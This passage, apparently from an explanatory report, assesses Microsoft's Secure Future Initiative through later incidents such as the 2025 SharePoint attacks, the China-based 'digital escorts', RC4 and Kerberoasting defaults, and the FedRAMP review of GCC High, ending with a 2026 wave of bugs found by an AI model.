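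Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, gave the most detailed praise. He regarded SFI as a second version of Gates's 2002 memo and said Microsoft had made "smart and substantive initial progress". He liked the investment in security staff, the performance reviews and the new accountability structures. The Governance Council reports to the CISO, who reports to senior leaders and the board, so Ellis was wrong to say that the new security leadership teams "report directly to the Microsoft Board of Directors", a point he called important. In the structure Microsoft described, the directors hear about cyber risk through one executive, not directly from the CISO's deputies.

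Two people at competing security companies, which stand to gain when customers doubt Microsoft, were less generous. Tom Gann of Trellix told Cybersecurity Dive that SFI was necessary and blamed Microsoft for most of the industry's zero days (flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists). Alex Stamos, then chief information security officer at SentinelOne, praised Microsoft for promoting "some smart people as deputy CISOs" and for including security in reviews, but said he had not yet seen "any practical, technical or transparency improvements".

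That was too harsh if taken literally, because Microsoft had already reported better protection for its signing keys and fuller public notice of cloud flaws. Stamos had a stronger point when he asked for a detailed technical update and root-cause analysis of Midnight Blizzard, partly so that other companies targeted by the same Russian service could learn from them. He also said that Microsoft had been quietly telling customers throughout 2024 that the hackers had stolen their information.

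Stamos said Microsoft had announced the breach "with no details", although its January 2024 guidance had described how the hackers got in. A root-cause analysis would also explain why the test account still lacked multifactor authentication, why a test application had such powerful access to the corporate environment, and why nobody had noticed either problem.

Microsoft does not appear to have published such an analysis since. Its web summaries of the three later reports contain none. The April 2025 summary discusses the methods Microsoft suspects Storm-0558 used but does not mention Midnight Blizzard.

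## What did later breaches and government reviews show?

The first official reaction to the reorganised programme came on 3 May 2024, the day Bell published his six pillars. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas applauded Microsoft "for its commitment to strengthen its security", as Livesay (2024) reported in *DHS chief Mayorkas highlights Microsoft cyber commitments following critical CSRB report*. Mayorkas was praising a plan, since Microsoft did not publish its first progress report until September.

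By April 2025, outsiders had a year of results to judge. The enterprise technology newsletter Runtime wrote in *Microsoft's progress one year into its "security reset"* that the company had not had a serious security incident since the reset. This is weak evidence in Microsoft's favour, because Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard had both been inside its systems for weeks before anyone noticed. Runtime also complained that several security services were still available only in a bundle costing about $20 more per user per month than the basic one.

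### The end of the review board's work

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the obvious body to check whether Microsoft had done what it promised. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in January 2025 the acting Homeland Security secretary, Benjamin Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. The Board lost its members while it was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had hacked nine US telecoms companies. The Trump administration kept the executive order that created the Board but had appointed no new members when Lawfare, a national security law publication, reviewed the Board's position.

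The department's deputy secretary, Troy Edgar, had told senators in February 2025 that it would bring the Board back "at the right time". Four senators asked for the Board's immediate return in a letter that Senator Warner's office (2025) published on 30 May. The department did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked about the letter.

No official body appears to have published an assessment of Microsoft's progress on the Board's recommendations since then. The outside evidence comes from attacks, journalism and a government review of one product, none of which was meant to measure SFI.

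### The SharePoint attacks

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for storing and sharing an organisation's documents. Customers can use it in Microsoft's cloud or run it on their own servers. The attacks of July 2025 affected only customers who ran it on their own servers.

According to Schmidt's commentary for the German technology publisher heise, *Microsofts Secure Future Initiative*, two Vietnamese researchers reported two critical flaws to Microsoft in May, with working examples of how to take over a server. Microsoft released fixes almost two months later, on 8 July. (The commentary gives 8 June, which does not fit its own account.) Attackers could get around one of the fixes by adding a slash to a web address. Microsoft began releasing replacements on 20 July, by which time several groups had taken over hundreds of servers.

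Even the new patches did not remove existing intruders. A SharePoint server has a machine key, a secret it uses to check that data sent back to it is genuine. An attacker who had copied the key could still get in after the server was patched, so customers also had to replace the key. Schmidt asked Microsoft why the patches did not replace the key automatically and got no answer. The signing key that Storm-0558 stole had posed a similar problem in 2023.

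Bloomberg's *SharePoint Hacks Turn Up Heat on Microsoft’s Cyber Overhaul* (2025) compared the attacks with the April progress report. The article, which Claims Journal reprinted, said attackers had been using the flaws since 7 July, a day before the first fixes. Microsoft blamed three Chinese groups, two of them with government ties. The targets included the US Department of Education.

Roger Cressey, a cybersecurity official under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush, told Bloomberg that the attacks were another reminder of Microsoft's "failure on making security a priority". Cressey is a consultant whose clients include some of Microsoft's competitors. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a long-standing critic, said the company "not only doesn't care about security" but makes billions selling protection against flaws in its own products. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, replied that SFI was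 speeding up the company's response to incidents, and that Microsoft had released three security updates within 72 hours.

Shaw's figure covers the emergency, when Microsoft did move fast, but not the two months in which the company had the researchers' findings and produced a fix that failed. The attacks tested the quality of Microsoft's patches for software that customers run themselves, and SFI's published figures barely measure that. The target time for fixing vulnerabilities, for example, covers cloud services. But Microsoft has always said that SFI covers its products too, and Shaw himself cited the programme in the company's defence, so it is fair to count the failed patch against SFI.

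Schmidt went much further and called SFI "just security theater". He concluded from two cases, SharePoint and Microsoft's use of engineers in China, that nothing had changed. The cases are better evidence that SFI's changes had not yet reached some older products and business arrangements. Neither bears on whether Microsoft moved its signing keys into protected hardware or closed millions of unused tenants.

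### Engineers in China

Schmidt's second case came from ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom. It reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The data on those systems was unclassified but highly sensitive, and some of it directly supported military operations. The department's rules limited access to US citizens, nationals and permanent residents. To comply, Microsoft had for nearly a decade relied on "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who acted on the foreign engineers' behalf.

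An engineer in China filed a request to do some work. An escort in the United States picked it up, met the engineer on a video call and entered the engineer's commands into the government system. The safeguard depended on escorts recognising harmful commands, and many could not. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour, with a security clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as "nice to have". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said escorts would have "no idea" if a script with an innocent name did something malicious.

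Microsoft said its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts received specific training. It also had an internal review process for requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he had helped develop the system, pointed to audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. ProPublica found no evidence that an engineer had used the arrangement to attack the government, but noted that this would be hard to know.

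Microsoft soon announced that it would stop using China-based engineers for Defense Department work. It also confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud (GCC), which serves civilian agencies. It would not say whether engineers in other countries would take over the Pentagon work or whether it would keep using escorts. By March 2026 it had stopped using China-based engineers in government systems generally.

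In late August 2025, the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern and opened an investigation, ProPublica reported. In September, it banned suppliers from using China-based staff on Pentagon systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica.

Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but ProPublica obtained a security plan the company had submitted to the Defense Department and found no mention of operations in China or foreign engineers. Microsoft declined to comment on the omission.

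The arrangement began years before SFI and continued for 20 months after SFI started. Microsoft ended it only after a news report. SFI's login measures would not have exposed the problem, because an escort who signs in with a passkey counts as well protected even if they then paste in a stranger's commands. The new deputy CISOs were responsible for finding this kind of risk, but their risk inventories are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included the escorts.

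### Windows defaults and the Ascension attack

On 10 September 2025 Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, to investigate Microsoft for "gross cybersecurity negligence". His main example was a ransomware attack on Ascension, one of the largest non-profit US hospital systems. Wyden (2025) wrote that in February 2024 a contractor on an Ascension laptop clicked a malicious link in Bing's search results. The hackers got from the laptop to the server that manages Ascension's user accounts. They then spread ransomware to thousands of computers and stole the data of 5.6 million patients.

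The hackers used a technique called Kerberoasting, named after Kerberos, the system that Windows networks use for logins. Any logged-in user can ask the network's central server for a ticket to a service, such as a database. The server encrypts part of the ticket with a key derived from the password of the account that runs the service. An attacker can then try millions of passwords against the ticket on another computer, where the network can't detect the attempts, until one works. If the service account has administrator privileges, the attacker gains them too.

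Attackers can test password guesses much faster against RC4, an old encryption method, than against the modern alternative, AES. Windows had supported AES since 2008, but its default settings still allowed RC4. Wyden's staff raised this with Microsoft in July 2024. That October the company published advice for customers and said it was working on an update to disable RC4, but it had not released it 11 months later. Wyden compared Microsoft to "an arsonist selling firefighting services", because it also sells security products to the customers its defaults expose.

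A Microsoft spokesperson replied that RC4 made up less than 0.1% of the company's traffic and that disabling it completely "would break many customer systems", according to The Star's *US Senator Wyden pushes FTC to investigate Microsoft for 'gross cybersecurity negligence'* (2025). Microsoft planned to turn RC4 off by default in certain Windows products from early 2026.

The risk of breaking systems is a real constraint, since a hospital cannot have its logins fail overnight. The traffic figure is less reassuring, because an attacker needs only one RC4 ticket. The danger depends on whether a server will issue one on request and has little to do with ordinary users' habits.

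Microsoft then did most of what Wyden had wanted. Microsoft's *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* (2025), published that December, named Kerberoasting as a reason to stop using RC4 and gave administrators tools to find the systems that still depended on it. Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) set out the change in three steps:

- **January 2026:** an update logged warnings about accounts that would be affected, and let administrators turn on the new behaviour early.
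- **April 2026:** servers began to assume AES for any service account without its own encryption setting, though administrators could reverse this.
- **July 2026:** Microsoft removed the option to reverse it.

Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) confirmed the last step on 14 July, 21 months after the company first said an update was coming. Administrators can still allow RC4 for individual services that need it. Attackers can also still guess weak passwords under AES, though more slowly.

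The FTC does not appear to have responded publicly to the letter. It has been investigating Microsoft since 2024, but that investigation concerns competition. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported that the agency had demanded information from at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors about Microsoft's licensing and other business practices.

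Like the SharePoint case, this one concerns software on customers' own networks. It is relevant to the principle of "secure by default", which holds that a product should be safe before the customer changes any settings. Microsoft eventually met that standard for RC4, but it knew about the problem throughout SFI's first two years, and it is hard to tell how long the change would have taken if a senator had not pressed for it.

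### The GCC High review

The federal review of GCC High, a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data, was the closest thing to an independent government inspection of Microsoft's cloud. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews cloud services so that each agency does not have to repeat the work, began the review in April 2020. ProPublica reconstructed it in March 2026 from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

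The reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data moves between Microsoft's servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without the diagrams, they could not confirm that data was protected at every step. Microsoft said the request was too difficult to meet for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, but they never moved on to the other services. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption happens, and later diagrams fell short of what the reviewers had asked for. Members of the team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

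In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the talks and told Microsoft it would have to start again to get authorisation. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department, which had used GCC High since 2020, sided with Microsoft. Melinda Rogers, the Justice official who had approved the product, criticised FedRAMP's work. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says there was "absolutely no connection" between the two.

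A new director restarted the review in the summer of 2024 with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. The team got through two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems, including in scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time. In its summary, the team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions, largely because several agencies already depended on it. A cover report warned agencies of unknown risks.

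John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had never set a standard for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing". That may explain some of the delay, although FedRAMP had given the company a template. Microsoft published a reply on the day the article appeared. In *Built on Trust*, Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and said that GCC High had passed a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP. He added that conditions on an authorisation are standard practice and that the service undergoes continuous monitoring and annual audits.

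Lorimer did not mention the diagrams or the reviewers' lack of confidence. His description is hard to reconcile with a final review that covered two services. The accredited assessors are also a weaker check than they sound, because Microsoft chose and paid them. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that two of these firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they could not get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and Coalfire declined to comment.

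Specialists with far more access than the public could not establish whether GCC High was secure, though this does not show that it is insecure. Most of the dispute took place before SFI, and Conrad ended the talks a few weeks before the programme launched. But the second review coincided with the first progress report, and its criticism of late fixes is consistent with Microsoft's own record of missed targets for cloud vulnerabilities.

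FedRAMP has since become less able to pursue such questions. It has about two dozen staff and its smallest budget in a decade, and the agency that houses it says its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Schneier (2026) shared the findings on his widely followed security blog in *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*.

### A flood of new bugs in 2026

Outside experts appear to have published little analysis of the November 2025 and July 2026 progress reports. A recording of an internal meeting, which ProPublica described in July 2026, gives a better view of Microsoft's position that year. The AI company Anthropic had given Microsoft early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in code, so that Microsoft could fix them before attackers had similar tools. In April alone, the model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint.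 It found hundreds more across products such as Microsoft 365 and Teams, and most of those bugs were still unpatched in mid-May.

A better search finds more bugs, so these numbers do not mean that Microsoft's software was getting worse. A bug is also less dangerous when Microsoft finds it before attackers do. But SharePoint, the target of a major attack the previous summer, still had many serious flaws two and a half years into SFI. One manager at the meeting said that "a lot of them are exploitable".

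On 14 July 2026, four days after the fourth progress report, Microsoft released patches for more than 600 bugs, about three times June's total, which had already seemed a record. It planned to fix some 300 moderate SharePoint bugs only after the serious ones. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official who now advises Anthropic, warned that an attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious one. Microsoft told ProPublica that it has long considered such combinations when deciding what to fix first, and that security remains its top priority.
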